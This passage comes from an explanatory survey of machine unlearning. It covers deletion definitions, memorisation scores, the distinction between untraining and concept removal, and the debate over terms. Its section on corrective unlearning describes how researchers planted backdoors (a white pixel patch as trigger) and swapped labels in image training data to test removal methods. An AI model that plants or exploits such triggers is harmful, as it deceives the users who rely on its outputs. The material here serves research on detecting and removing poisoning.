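# Machine unlearning as a family of deletion problems

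## What deleting something from a trained model means

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of some data, knowledge or ability from a trained machine-learning model. Such a model consists of many numbers, called weights or parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a collection of examples.

The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang argued in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* that computer systems should be able to forget a piece of data along with everything derived from it. In one of their examples, a member of their laboratory lent a laptop to a friend, who searched Google for the television show "Jeopardy!". The lender kept getting news about the show on his phone, even after he deleted the search from his history. Deleting the search did not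 remove the preference that the recommendation software had already inferred from it.

### Why a deleted row leaves its effect behind

Deleting a row from a database deletes the record, apart from any backups, but a neural network has no separate place for each training example. Training usually runs through the examples in small random batches, and after each batch it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each batch starts from the weights the previous one left, so one patient's record affects the step in which it appears and every later step, including those that use only other patients' records. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2022) lists this randomness and step-by-step dependence among the main obstacles to deletion. If the model were only the average of a hundred heights, one could remove a height by subtracting it from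 the total and dividing by ninety-nine, but no such subtraction undoes a long series of weight changes that each depended on the ones before.

Deleting the row may keep the record out of future models, but it leaves existing models unchanged. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) make this point in *Descent-to-Delete* and add that future models can inherit the record's influence if they take an older model as an input. The remaining influence may matter a good deal to the person concerned. Cao and Yang cite an attack on a model that recommended doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Given the model and some demographic facts about a patient, an attacker could infer the patient's genetic markers with up to 75% accuracy.

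### Who wants deletion, and why

Requests for erasure drove the early research. By October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links under a ruling by the European Union's highest court on the "right to be forgotten", and Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation now gives people a right to have their data erased. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, observes that policymakers did not have machine learning in mind, and that the right is easy to act on only where a provider stores user data in a structured way. Medical research has the same difficulty. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) begins with an email in which the UK Biobank told researchers that some participants had withdrawn. The Biobank holds genetic and medical records from half a million participants, and researchers had already trained thousands of classifiers on them.

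Copyright is another motive. Publishers and artists may want their work removed from a model whose developer trained on it without permission. A newspaper can list its own articles, but, as Liu notes, it cannot list every quotation and paraphrase of them elsewhere in the training data. The third common motive is to remove dangerous knowledge from a general-purpose model, meaning anything that would help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Cao and Yang gave different reasons: privacy, usability, and security in the sense of cleaning a malware detector after an attacker had planted false examples in its training data.

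These motives call for different standards of proof. Someone who withdraws data under a legal right may want evidence that the data is really gone. A developer who wants a safer model will often settle for good results on a test. Liu cites WMDP, a benchmark that measures a model's hazardous knowledge, as such a test.

### The model that would have existed otherwise

Nearly all definitions of deletion are based on a comparison with a hypothetical model. The *forget set*, $S$, consists of the examples an operator gives a deletion method to show what to remove. The *retain set* consists of the examples on which the model should still work as before. In the classic setting, this is the rest of the training data $D$, written $D \setminus S$. The *retrained reference* is the hypothetical model that training without the unwanted material would have produced. If $A$ is the training procedure, the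 original model is $A(D)$ and the retrained reference is $A(D \setminus S)$. This formula applies to untraining, which removes only the influence of the listed examples. In concept removal, the listed examples illustrate a wider topic or ability, so the reference must be a model trained without any examples of that topic or ability.

Anyone with the data and enough computing power can produce the retrained reference by training again. Ginart and colleagues conclude that deletion is difficult only because of the computation it requires, which sets it apart from privacy. A system that published its whole dataset would protect nobody's privacy, yet it could honour a deletion request by publishing again without the record. Retraining can be slow, though. Cao and Yang found that Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, took over a day to retrain without one polluted sample, while their own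 deletion procedure took less than a second.

Exact unlearning means that a deletion procedure $U$ gives what retraining would have given. Because training involves chance (in the starting weights, for instance, and in the order of the batches), retraining twice on the same data gives two slightly different models. The definition therefore compares probabilities. For every set $R$ of possible models,

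$$\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]=\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R].$$

Deletion must produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining without the deleted data. The resulting weights need not match those of any particular retrained model.

Approximate unlearning loosens the equality by two small numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Ginart and colleagues proposed the idea, which comes from differential privacy, a theory of how little a published result may reveal about any one person in the data. Neel and colleagues extended it to long sequences of additions and deletions. One inequality limits what deletion may leave behind:

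$$\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]+\delta.$$

Let $R$ be the set of models that reproduce a withdrawn patient's diagnosis. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, so $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105. If retraining would produce a model in $R$ in 20% of runs, deletion may do so in at most about 23%, and if retraining would never produce one, the limit for deletion is 1%.

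The other inequality swaps the two sides, and it guards against deleting too much:

$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta.$$

Now let $R$ be the set of models that classify a certain forgotten photograph correctly. If 90% of retrained models would do so, because they learned enough from other photographs, then at least about 80% of the models after deletion must do so as well. A method that made the model fail on that photograph every time would violate the definition. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) stress in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that, under the classic definition, a model can still be right about examples in the forget set after a successful deletion, which newcomers easily miss. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two inequalities together reduce to the exact definition. The mathematics does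 not determine how small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ should be, and Liu asks who should decide.

Neel and colleagues distinguish guarantees that cover only the published model from those that also cover everything the operator keeps. Some of their procedures add random noise to the weights before publication and store the noiseless version for use in the next deletion. The published model then satisfies the inequalities, but the stored one need not. Neel and colleagues call a procedure "perfect" only if its saved state satisfies them too. The weaker guarantee may be enough for an outsider who sees only published models, but it offers no protection if the stored copy leaks.

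A model and a forget set may not be enough to determine the retrained reference. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, show this with a simple learner that takes labelled points on a line and returns the leftmost positive point as its cut-off. Suppose one dataset has positive points at 3, 5 and 9, and another has them at 3, 8 and 9. The learner returns 3 for both. If the point at 3 is deleted, the retrained reference is 5 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. A deletion method that receives only the model (the number 3) and the forget set (the point at 3) has the same information in both cases, so it must give the same answer, or the same spread of answers, which cannot be close to both 5 and 8. Either training must store more about the data than it otherwise would, or the deletion method must have access to something besides the model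 and the forget set. This result is about simple learners under a strict definition, which has to hold for every dataset and every request, so a method of this kind may still do well on a particular network. But success in one case gives no general assurance, and several common methods for neural networks use only the model and the forget set, or little else.

Liu concludes that an auditor who sees only a model's weights may be unable to confirm even an exact deletion, because different datasets can yield the same weights.

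### How much a model owes to one example

How far the original model lies from the retrained reference depends on the example. The *memorisation score* measures how much more often a model gets an example right when that example was in its training data. For example $i$, with input $x_i$ and correct label $y_i$, the formula is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,D,i)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{x_i\})}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

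where $f$ is a model that training happens to produce. Consider a photograph of a cat that someone has labelled "chair". Models that trained on it give the label "chair" 95% of the time, and models that did not give it 10% of the time. The score is $0.95-0.10=0.85$. An ordinary photograph of a cat, with the right label, might come out at 97% and 96%, which is a score of 0.01. (The percentages are invented; the mislabelled cat is an example of Triantafillou and colleagues.) Untraining the mislabelled photograph has to change the model's answer in most cases, because the answer came almost wholly from that one example. For the ordinary photograph the retrained reference would hardly answer differently, since thousands of other cats teach the same lesson, and as far as that answer goes the right course is to leave the model alone.

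The score describes one example at a time, so it can mislead. If the same odd photograph appears twice in the training data, removing either copy changes almost nothing, so both score near zero, even though removing both would change a great deal.

*Cross-influence* applies the same subtraction to a different example. It measures how much the presence of example $i$ in training changes the model's success on example $j$:

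$$\mathrm{xinf}(A,D,i,j)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_j)=y_j]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{x_i\})}[f(x_j)=y_j].$$

If training on one photograph of a rare bird raises a model's chance of answering correctly on another photograph of the same species from 40% to 70%, the first photograph's cross-influence on the second is 0.30. Removing the first faithfully then makes the model worse on the second, which nobody asked to delete. Triantafillou and colleagues take the term from *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the record with a random one instead of leaving it out.

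Measuring these quantities directly takes a great deal of computation, because each example requires many models trained without it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated that a dataset of 50,000 examples would require millions of training runs. They instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data, and for every example compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training examples had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Many of these were outliers or had wrong labels, but many others were merely unusual and were useful for training. Removing the whole group from training lowered accuracy on new photographs by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for a random group of the same size. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641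 pairs in which one memorised training photograph noticeably improved the result on one test photograph. An example with a high memorisation score can therefore still be useful, and deleting it may lower accuracy even if the model is perfectly retrained without it.

### Where the knowledge can sit

An ordinary neural network stores most of its knowledge in weights that it uses for every input, and that knowledge may be in layers before the last. Feldman and Zhang tried to find memorised examples in CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, with less computation. They trained a network once on all the data, then froze everything except its last layer and retrained that layer on many random subsets. This method failed completely to detect the memorised examples. Evidently the earlier layers had already absorbed them, so a last layer that had never trained on an example could still classify it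 correctly. A deletion method that altered only the last layer of such a network would likewise leave what the earlier layers had absorbed.

Designers can also divide a model into modules that each depend on their own portion of the data, which Ginart and colleagues call modularity. Deleting an example then means recomputing the module that used it. Some methods achieve exact deletion this way.

Knowledge also appears in a network's *activations*, the intermediate numbers each layer computes from an input. The network computes them afresh for each input, so they do not store knowledge as weights do, but a concept such as a person's gender may be easy to read off from them. Some methods of *concept erasure* remove such a concept from the activations. Triantafillou and colleagues caution that the guarantee of removal may hold only for a chosen class of classifiers, such as linear ones, which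 base their decision on a weighted sum of the activations. A more complex classifier might still recover the concept, and success by this standard does not imply that the weights resemble those of a retrained reference.

Finally, a model can consult an external store. The nearest-neighbour method keeps its training examples in a list and classifies a new input by looking up the most similar ones, so deleting an example from the list immediately deletes it from the model. Similarly, when a language model searches a collection of documents before it answers, deleting a document removes any information the model could find only there. If the developer also trained the model on that document, deleting it from the collection does not change the weights.

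## Why unlearning is several problems rather than one

A hospital might have to delete one patient's record from a model, while a developer might want a model to lose all knowledge of nerve agents. Both would call the task unlearning, and both would probably start by giving a deletion method some examples. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the two tasks have different reference models, so a method or test that suits one may be useless for the other.

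Kurmanji and three co-authors developed an earlier version of this idea in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*. They studied three uses of deletion: removing biases, correcting confusion caused by wrong labels, and protecting users' privacy. They argued that each use needs its own definition of forgetting and its own measures, yet their method, SCRUB, was consistently among the best on the measures for all three. Different problems therefore do not always need different methods, and the case for separating them has to rest on examples where the right outcomes differ.

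### Two reference models

In statistical terms, training lowers a model's error on a finite set of examples, while learning lowers its error on the whole population from which those examples come. Triantafillou and colleagues pair each with its reverse. Untraining undoes the effect of having trained on the forget set $S$, and its reference is the familiar $A(D\setminus S)$. Concept removal, for which they reserve the word "unlearning", has to reach every example of the same kind. Let $S_{\text{full}}$ be all the examples in the training data that show the concept, so that $S\subseteq S_{\text{full}}$. Concept removal succeeds if

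$$U(A(D),S,D)\approx A(D\setminus S_{\text{full}}),$$

where $\approx$ means that the two spreads of possible models are hard to tell apart. The method receives only $S$ as its guide to the concept, yet the result should match a model that trained on none of $S_{\text{full}}$. It therefore has to generalise from the examples in $S$, much as training does. If $S$ already contains every example of the concept, the two tasks coincide.

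Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dataset of shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three examples still classifies the two circles correctly, because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong, because few other stars remain. Untraining should give the same result. Removing the concept "circle or star" should instead give a model that fails on every circle and every star, assuming a model never trained on either would fail on them.

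Untraining may change nothing, change only the model's answers on the forget set, or change its answers elsewhere as well, depending on the examples' memorisation scores and cross-influence. In all these cases, concept removal aims for the model to do no better on the forget set than a model never trained on the concept.

Suppose the forget set holds fifty ordinary cat photographs, none of them memorised, from a collection with thousands of cat photographs. Untraining all fifty means leaving the model unchanged, as it does for a single ordinary photograph, but using the same fifty to remove the concept "cat" would take a large change. Untraining needs no change here only because the retain set contains many similar photographs. If the fifty were the only cats in the collection, retraining without them would change the model a great deal, even though each could still have a low memorisation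 score.

If a model was trained with differential privacy, an operator can untrain any single record by doing nothing, whatever else is in the data. Such training produces nearly the same distribution of models with or without any one record, so the original model already satisfies the inequalities for approximate deletion. The guarantee weakens as the forget set grows. When $\delta=0$, the standard bound for $k$ records replaces $\varepsilon$ with $k\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and fifty records, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ in the inequalities grows to $e^{5}$, or about 148, which guarantees very little.

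Private training still lets a model learn what many records have in common. A model trained privately on thousands of patients may predict a disease very well. Removing that ability would require a substantial change to the model, even though untraining any single patient requires no change.

The choice of reference also affects which tests make sense. A *membership inference attack* predicts whether a given example was in a model's training data. If the attack fails on the forget set, that is some evidence of untraining, but poor evidence that the model has lost dangerous knowledge, since it may have learned the same subject from documents outside the forget set.

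Concept removal poses a separate difficulty because a few examples do not determine a concept. Three photographs of Siamese cats could stand for Siamese cats, cats or pets. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that in practice nobody may be able to list $S_{\text{full}}$. They also accept that some abilities have no natural $S_{\text{full}}$, and they leave these outside their definition. An image model's ability to detect edges, for instance, may come from a great many different pictures.

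### When the developer finds only part of the bad data

Corrupted training data allows an experimental test of the distinction. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, consider a developer who discovers that someone has tampered with a training set but can identify only some of the tampered examples. Let $S_m$ be the set of all tampered examples and $S$ the subset the developer has found, so $\alpha=|S|/|S_m|$ is the fraction found. Retraining without $S$ is the ideal solution when $\alpha=1$, but when $\alpha<1$ the retain set still contains tampered examples, and a retrained model can learn the same fault again.

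Goel and colleagues planted two kinds of fault in image datasets. To create a backdoor, they whitened 0.3% of the pixels in the bottom right corner of some training images and labeled those images as a single class, so that the model would misclassify any picture with the white patch. To create a label swap, they exchanged the labels of half the images in two classes, such as cats and dogs. They then ran several deletion methods with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1, and measured accuracy separately on the affected kind of image and on all other images.

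Tampering with 1% of the training data was enough to defeat retraining even when the developer knew 80% of the tampered examples. In a collection of 50,000 images, that would leave 100 unidentified tampered images. Methods that imitate retraining also failed, as one should expect, because the model they imitate has the fault. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights that matter unusually much for the forget set, removed the backdoor with only 10% of the tampered images known. But it also lowered overall accuracy significantly and failed completely on the label swap, so no method that Goel and colleagues tested could deal with both faults.

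Triantafillou and colleagues cite these results as evidence that methods for untraining do not carry over to concept removal. The results support that claim, though they come from image classifiers of modest size. The known examples were also a random sample of the tampered ones, which favours the developer, because a developer who found only the crudest tampering would have a less representative forget set.

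Goel and colleagues explain that computation is the main obstacle when a developer knows everything that has to be removed, but more computing power does not help when only some of the bad data has been found. The developer then has to infer from the known examples what the unknown ones have in common, which may be impossible if there are few examples and the fault was designed to be hard to see. In their poisoning experiments, the known set had 500 images, each described by 3,072 numbers. Successfully removing the effect of bad data should raise accuracy on the images it affected, whereas removing a correct but private record usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

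Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, assume that the developer no longer has the training data. In place of a forget set, they use a small collection of examples with the suspected kind of corruption, which need not come from the original data. They train the model briefly on these examples, which strengthens the fault, and record how the weights move. They then subtract a chosen multiple of that movement from the original weights. If the model never trained on these examples before, there is nothing to untrain, and only concept removal makes sense. Developers of large language models often can't inspect the original training data, because they start from a model that another company trained.

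### Why removing data does not settle what a model can say

A model that matches the right reference may still produce what its developer wanted to remove. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things a developer might want to remove. *Observed information* is in the training data itself, such as a sentence with Susan's phone number. *Latent information* is what a model can derive from the data. If one training document mentions that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday, and another mentions that Susan lives in Philadelphia, the model may be able to derive that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. *Higher-order concepts* are complex combinations of observed and latent information, such as Spiderman, artistic style and mathematical reasoning.

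An operator can delete a sentence from a dataset and retrain, but it is often unclear which sentences gave rise to latent information or a higher-order concept, and retraining affects these only indirectly. If a developer removes every copyrighted image of Spiderman and retrains, the new model may still draw a figure that resembles him by combining what it learned from the remaining pictures. This is even easier if the developer overlooked photographs of people in Halloween costumes. The developer could also remove comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form, but the model would then lose much that nobody wanted to delete. Choosing $S_{\text{full}}$ for a real concept is difficult for the same reason.

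Users can also supply the missing information themselves. Cooper and colleagues describe a developer who removes one person's records but keeps those of similar people. A user then enters the person's address and demographic details, and the model infers something sensitive about the person's health. A model retrained without the person's records would make the same inference, so the inference does not show that untraining failed.

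Suppression has the opposite limitation. A filter can stop a model's answer from reaching the user, but the model still depends on the data, so a filter does not resolve a person's complaint that a company used their data without consent. In other cases, the law requires suppression. As Cooper and colleagues note, the European Union's highest court ruled in 2019 that Google should hide certain results from its search index in the relevant jurisdictions, without necessarily requiring it to delete the underlying data.

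Cooper and colleagues conclude that removal is often neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling outputs. They add that controlling outputs does not control what people do with them, since a harmless answer can still serve a harmful purpose. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often a retrained model would produce the unwanted material. They accept that removal may make such outputs less likely, which may be enough for some purposes.

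### The dispute over the word

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, agree that researchers use "unlearning" for too many things. They would reserve the term for deleting a precisely specified set of training data, with success judged by closeness to a model retrained without it. Triantafillou and colleagues call that untraining and use "unlearning" for a different problem.

Yoon and colleagues would exclude the other goals because they depend on a policy decision about what a model should or should not do. If a developer wants a model to forget how to make bombs, someone has to decide whether it should also forget general chemistry. If the model is to forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. A request to forget Stephen King might cover his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussion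 of the films.

They sort the other work called unlearning into five overlapping categories according to its aim. Output likelihood suppression lowers the probability that the model gives certain answers. Representation obfuscation distorts the model's activations so that its answers on a topic become unreliable. Knowledge editing replaces one answer with another. Behavioural refusal trains the model to reply that it does not know. Inference-time interventions leave the weights unchanged and control the deployed system by other means, such as filters or changes to the prompt.

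Yoon and colleagues are mainly worried about *derived capabilities*, meaning abilities that come from the forget set but extend beyond its examples. For example, a company might train a model on mathematical reasoning copied from a competitor's model without permission, and later have to delete that data's influence. The company could train the model to refuse the copied problems, and a test on those problems would suggest that the deletion had worked. But if the model is still better at mathematics in general than it would have been without the copied data, the data still influences it. Under the retraining standard, the model has to lose any ability the retrained reference would lack, even if the company would rather keep it.

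Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and co-authors in which the forget sets consisted entirely of poisoned examples. Existing methods often failed to remove the behaviour the poison had caused, across several kinds of attack and model. Deletion methods can therefore fail on corrupted data for reasons other than not finding all of it.

The two papers use different vocabulary, but both call on researchers to name the reference model behind a claim. They disagree about goals such as removing dangerous knowledge. Triantafillou and colleagues hold that these goals have a reference in $A(D\setminus S_{\text{full}})$, while Yoon and colleagues treat them as a matter of policy. Both positions can be right. Deciding which training documents count as examples of "bomb-making" is a policy choice, and once someone has made it, a retrained reference exists in principle. If nobody can decide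 which documents count, or if the ability comes from almost everything in the training data, no such reference is available.

Some researchers would rather keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues find this reasonable if each qualifier has a stated guarantee and a baseline. They object when researchers promise to delete data but report only that the model no longer answers. Triantafillou and colleagues are less happy with the similar pair "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", because it is unclear whether the terms describe the procedure's input or its outcome. The same forget set might lead to no change, failure on a few examples or the loss of a whole concept. They argue that common definitions, rather than a separate one in each paper, would make it easier to compare results and choose suitable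 tests.

A more practical objection is that refusing to answer is enough. If the danger is that users will extract private data or instructions for a weapon, a system that reliably withholds them prevents this. Yoon and colleagues accept this where the only aim is to control outputs. They add that researchers have often recovered supposedly deleted material by rewording questions or training the model a little further, and that a model can keep a derived capability however often it refuses to answer. The strength of the objection therefore depends on who has access to the model, and it is much stronger for a company that keeps its model on its own servers than for one that publishes the weights.

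Others object that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier language model just for a comparison. Yoon and colleagues answer that a standard can be correct even if it is expensive to meet, and that researchers can use a substitute if they state what it approximates. A researcher might repeat only the later training stage that introduced the data, retrain a smaller model, or use the last version saved before the data was added. These substitutes are useful but imperfect. For example, a smaller model may not store the same material in the same way.

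Another objection is that the retrained model itself may invent an answer because it lacks the facts, or give the forbidden answer because it learned the facts elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues reply that accuracy and secrecy are separate goals, which a developer who wants them should state and test separately. This reply keeps the definition intact, but it implies that meeting the definition may not solve the developer's actual problem.

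### Four forms of deletion and some rival divisions

A developer who knows what to delete still has to decide how well the deletion must hold and whether the method can make use of the model's structure. Most of the research falls under four forms of deletion:

- Behavioural deletion means that the model no longer produces the material under a stated set of prompts.
- Robust deletion means that the material stays gone after someone alters the weights, for instance by further training.
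- Model-family-specific deletion uses, or has to allow for, the structure of one kind of model, such as an image generator.
- Mechanistic deletion acts on the components that researchers have found, or designed, to hold the knowledge.

This is one way to organise the literature, not a standard classification, and the forms overlap. Behavioural and robust deletion are defined by what must be true afterwards, while model-family-specific and mechanistic deletion are defined by how a method uses the model's structure. A researcher might find the weights that store a fact and set them to zero, which is mechanistic deletion, and then check the result with prompts, further training or both. If those weights belong to one component of a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each input through only a few of its networks, the deletion is also specific to a model family. The distinction between untraining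 and concept removal applies within all four forms.

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, instead sort methods for language models by intention. Removal-intended methods are meant to eliminate the knowledge inside the model, while suppression-intended methods are meant to restrict the output, even though the knowledge may remain. *Gradient ascent*, a common method that runs training in reverse on the forget set to raise the model's error there, is hard to place in this scheme. Ren and colleagues class it as removal-intended but note evidence that it may only suppress knowledge, and Yoon and colleagues put it under output likelihood suppression. Ren and colleagues also class methods that locate and prune the relevant parameters as suppression, although these methods change the stored weights directly. A method's label therefore depends on whether one classifies it by its purpose, its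 mechanism or its result.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, sort unlearning results into three levels, from weakest to strongest. *Behavioural suppression* means the model does not produce the material under ordinary prompts. *Representation-level attenuation* means traces inside the model are weaker but partly recoverable. *True forgetting* means the model is equivalent to one trained without the forget set. They consider suppression enough against someone who can only send prompts and wants the model to reproduce copyrighted text, but hold that memorised personal data needs attenuation, and that hazardous knowledge and backdoors need true forgetting. None of the methods they review reliably achieves true forgetting.

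The ladder is useful because, like the distinction between behavioural and robust deletion, it ties the strength of deletion to an attacker's access. However, reaching its top level, true forgetting, does not guarantee that a backdoor is gone. The retrained models of Goel and colleagues met this standard exactly, since they had never trained on the forget set, but they could still have the backdoor because undiscovered poison remained in the retain set. A retrained model may also fail the bottom level, suppression, by answering questions about the deleted material with what it learned from other sources. The ladder measures how strong a deletion is, but a developer also has to know how much of the topic the forget set covers.

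Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Unlearn*, divide deletion tasks by model size and dataset size. They recommend retraining for a simple model with a small dataset. They consider retraining a complex model impractical even when the dataset is small, and they regard complex models with large datasets, such as large language models, as the hardest case. Their method is mainly for simple models with very large datasets. They train a small neural network to predict the retrained weights from the original weights and a numerical summary of the data. On a dataset of 11 million records, this network deleted one record from a simple classifier 422,500 times faster than retraining. That figure counts only a single run of the finished network and excludes the preparation, which includes training many small models with and without some of their data. They also note that the network may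 itself contain information about the person whose record was deleted, in which case the operator has to retrain it too.

Their division helps with untraining, where the main obstacle is the computation required. It helps less with concept removal, because even a developer with a small model and plenty of computing power has to decide what belongs to the concept.

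## How stored and shared knowledge makes deletion easy or hard

Two deletion requests of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty, even for the same model. The usual explanation is that the difficulty depends on how the model stores the material and what else in the model uses it. This explanation covers at least three properties. The model may have memorised the material, meaning that its answer depends on having trained on particular examples. The material may be *entangled* with what has to stay, meaning that the two share structure inside the model, such as weights or activations. Or the model may be able to infer the material from facts that nobody asked to delete.

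How a model stores a fact doesn't determine whether other facts depend on it or imply it. A model that can produce a stranger's telephone number has almost certainly memorised it, but little else depends on the number and nothing else implies it. A patient's diagnosis may follow from a prescription that stays in the data, even if the model stores each fact in separate weights.

### What makes a forget set hard to delete

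Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, carried out the first study of which properties of a forget set make deletion difficult. They used image classifiers and untraining, so the target was the retrained reference. Their "tug-of-war" score is

$$\mathrm{ToW}=(1-d_{\text{forget}})(1-d_{\text{retain}})(1-d_{\text{test}}),$$

where each $d$ is the gap in accuracy between the model after deletion and the retrained reference, on the forget set, the retain set and new images. A perfect match scores 1. Forgetting too much lowers the score just as forgetting too little does.

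To measure entanglement, they took each image's *embedding* $\phi_i$, the list of activations just before the classifier's last layer. Let $K$ be the retain set and $S$ the forget set, with average embeddings $\mu_K$ and $\mu_S$, and let $\mu$ be the average over all the training data. The entanglement score is

$$\mathrm{ES}=\frac{\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i\in K}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_K\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_S\rVert^2}{\frac12\left(\lVert\mu_K-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_S-\mu\rVert^2\right)}.$$

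The numerator measures how widely each set spreads, and the denominator measures how far apart their centres are. Suppose each embedding is a single number and the retain set's embeddings are 0 and 2. A forget set at 9 and 11 scores about 0.1, while one at 1 and 3, which overlaps the retain set, scores 8.

Zhao and colleagues ranked the training images by distance from the overall average and took three forget sets of 3,000 images each from different parts of the ranking. The most distant images formed the least entangled set. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the sets had entanglement scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every deletion method did worse on the most entangled set than on the least entangled one, but the size of the drop varied widely. SCRUB's tug-of-war score fell only from 0.944 to 0.920, while the score for random relabelling, which trains the model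 on wrong labels for the forget set, fell from 0.767 to 0.443.

This experiment is weaker evidence about entanglement than it looks. The original model, with nothing deleted, also scored worse on the most entangled set (0.759, against 0.944 on the least entangled). The retrained reference got about 95% of the least entangled forget set right but only 77% of the most entangled one, so the target was further from the original model. The entangled images were also more memorised, with an average memorisation score of 0.39 against 0.08, so the experiment varied two properties at once.

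Zhao and colleagues suggest that relabelling suffers because a wrong label given to one image spreads to its near neighbours in the retain set. Their detailed figures do not support this for SalUn, a relabelling method that changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set. On the most entangled CIFAR-10 set, SalUn kept almost 100% accuracy on the retain set. It lost points because its accuracy on the forget set was only 41%, far below the reference's 77%.

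A separate experiment used forget sets with low, medium and high memorisation scores. Leaving the model alone scored 0.988 on the least memorised images, better than any deletion method, but only 0.231 on the most memorised. Most methods got worse as memorisation rose, but the relabelling methods improved, with SalUn rising from 0.774 to 0.886. Relabelling greatly lowers accuracy on the forget set, which is right only for images that the retrained reference would also get wrong.

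An operator can use this by sorting the forget set first. Zhao and colleagues divided a forget set into thirds by memorisation score. They left the least memorised third alone, fine-tuned on the retain set for the middle third, and applied SalUn to the most memorised third. On CIFAR-10 this scored 0.965, compared with 0.849 for the best single method they applied to the whole set at once. Dividing the set at random usually gave worse results, so the gain came from the sorting. Exact memorisation scores take a lot of computation, but the model's average confidence in the correct label during training gave similar results and is easy to record.

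In the memorisation experiment, most methods did worst on the most memorised set, even though it was the least entangled of the three, so memorisation seems to matter in its own right. The least memorised set had an entanglement score above 21,000, far higher than any set in the entanglement experiment. It still needed no deletion, because entanglement can make untraining harder only if there is something to untrain.

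### Facts that appear many times

A fact may be very hard to remove when a model learned it from many documents, even though any one of those documents is easy to unlearn.

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested whether facts a model sees more often are harder to unlearn. They trained four small language models, of 20 to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies, showing one group of people's biographies ten times as often as the others. They used questions and answers about some of these people as the forget set. In the smallest model, gradient ascent pushed accuracy on questions about employers below 20% for frequent and rare people alike. But when the model was given the start of a biography to continue, it still did about 20 percentage points better on the frequent people. Larger models failed the questions just as badly but preserved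 more of the biographies.

Krishnan and colleagues found the same effect of frequency in OLMo-7B, a language model with public training data. They compared real facts, such as capitals and book authors, that were frequent or rare in that data. The frequent facts appeared at least 100 times as often as the rare ones.

Counting documents may not be enough to predict difficulty. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) argues that difficulty also depends on a model's *circuits*, groups of components that carry out a computation together. The paper scores examples by the circuits they involve, independently of any deletion method, and uses the scores to build easy and hard forget sets. The same deletion method does better on the easy sets.

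### A test that changes the model and keeps the data

If entanglement causes damage, the same deletion should do less damage to a less entangled model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this directly in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. Earlier studies had kept the model fixed and varied either the data, as Zhao and colleagues did, or the deletion method.

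The experiment used six language models of 254 million parameters each, trained on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Biology articles, about 3.7% of the tokens, formed the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed a separate "adjacent" category, used to test the models after deletion but not to perform the deletion. The remaining articles formed the retain set.

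To vary entanglement, Wybitul and colleagues used selective gradient masking, a training method that steers what a model learns about one topic into a small reserved group of weights. They applied masking to the six models for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training steps, and trained normally during any earlier steps. They left the reserved weights in place afterwards and applied the deletion methods without using any information about how the models had been trained.

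To check that the masking had worked, they compared the last layer's average activations on biology articles with those on other articles, using the entanglement score of Zhao and colleagues and two standard statistical distances. By all three measures, biology articles separated further from the rest as masking increased, with the largest step between 40% and 60%. As a control, they compared the adjacent and retain articles, which they had treated alike in training. These also separated, though three to four times less, probably because articles on medicine and chemistry contain some biology.

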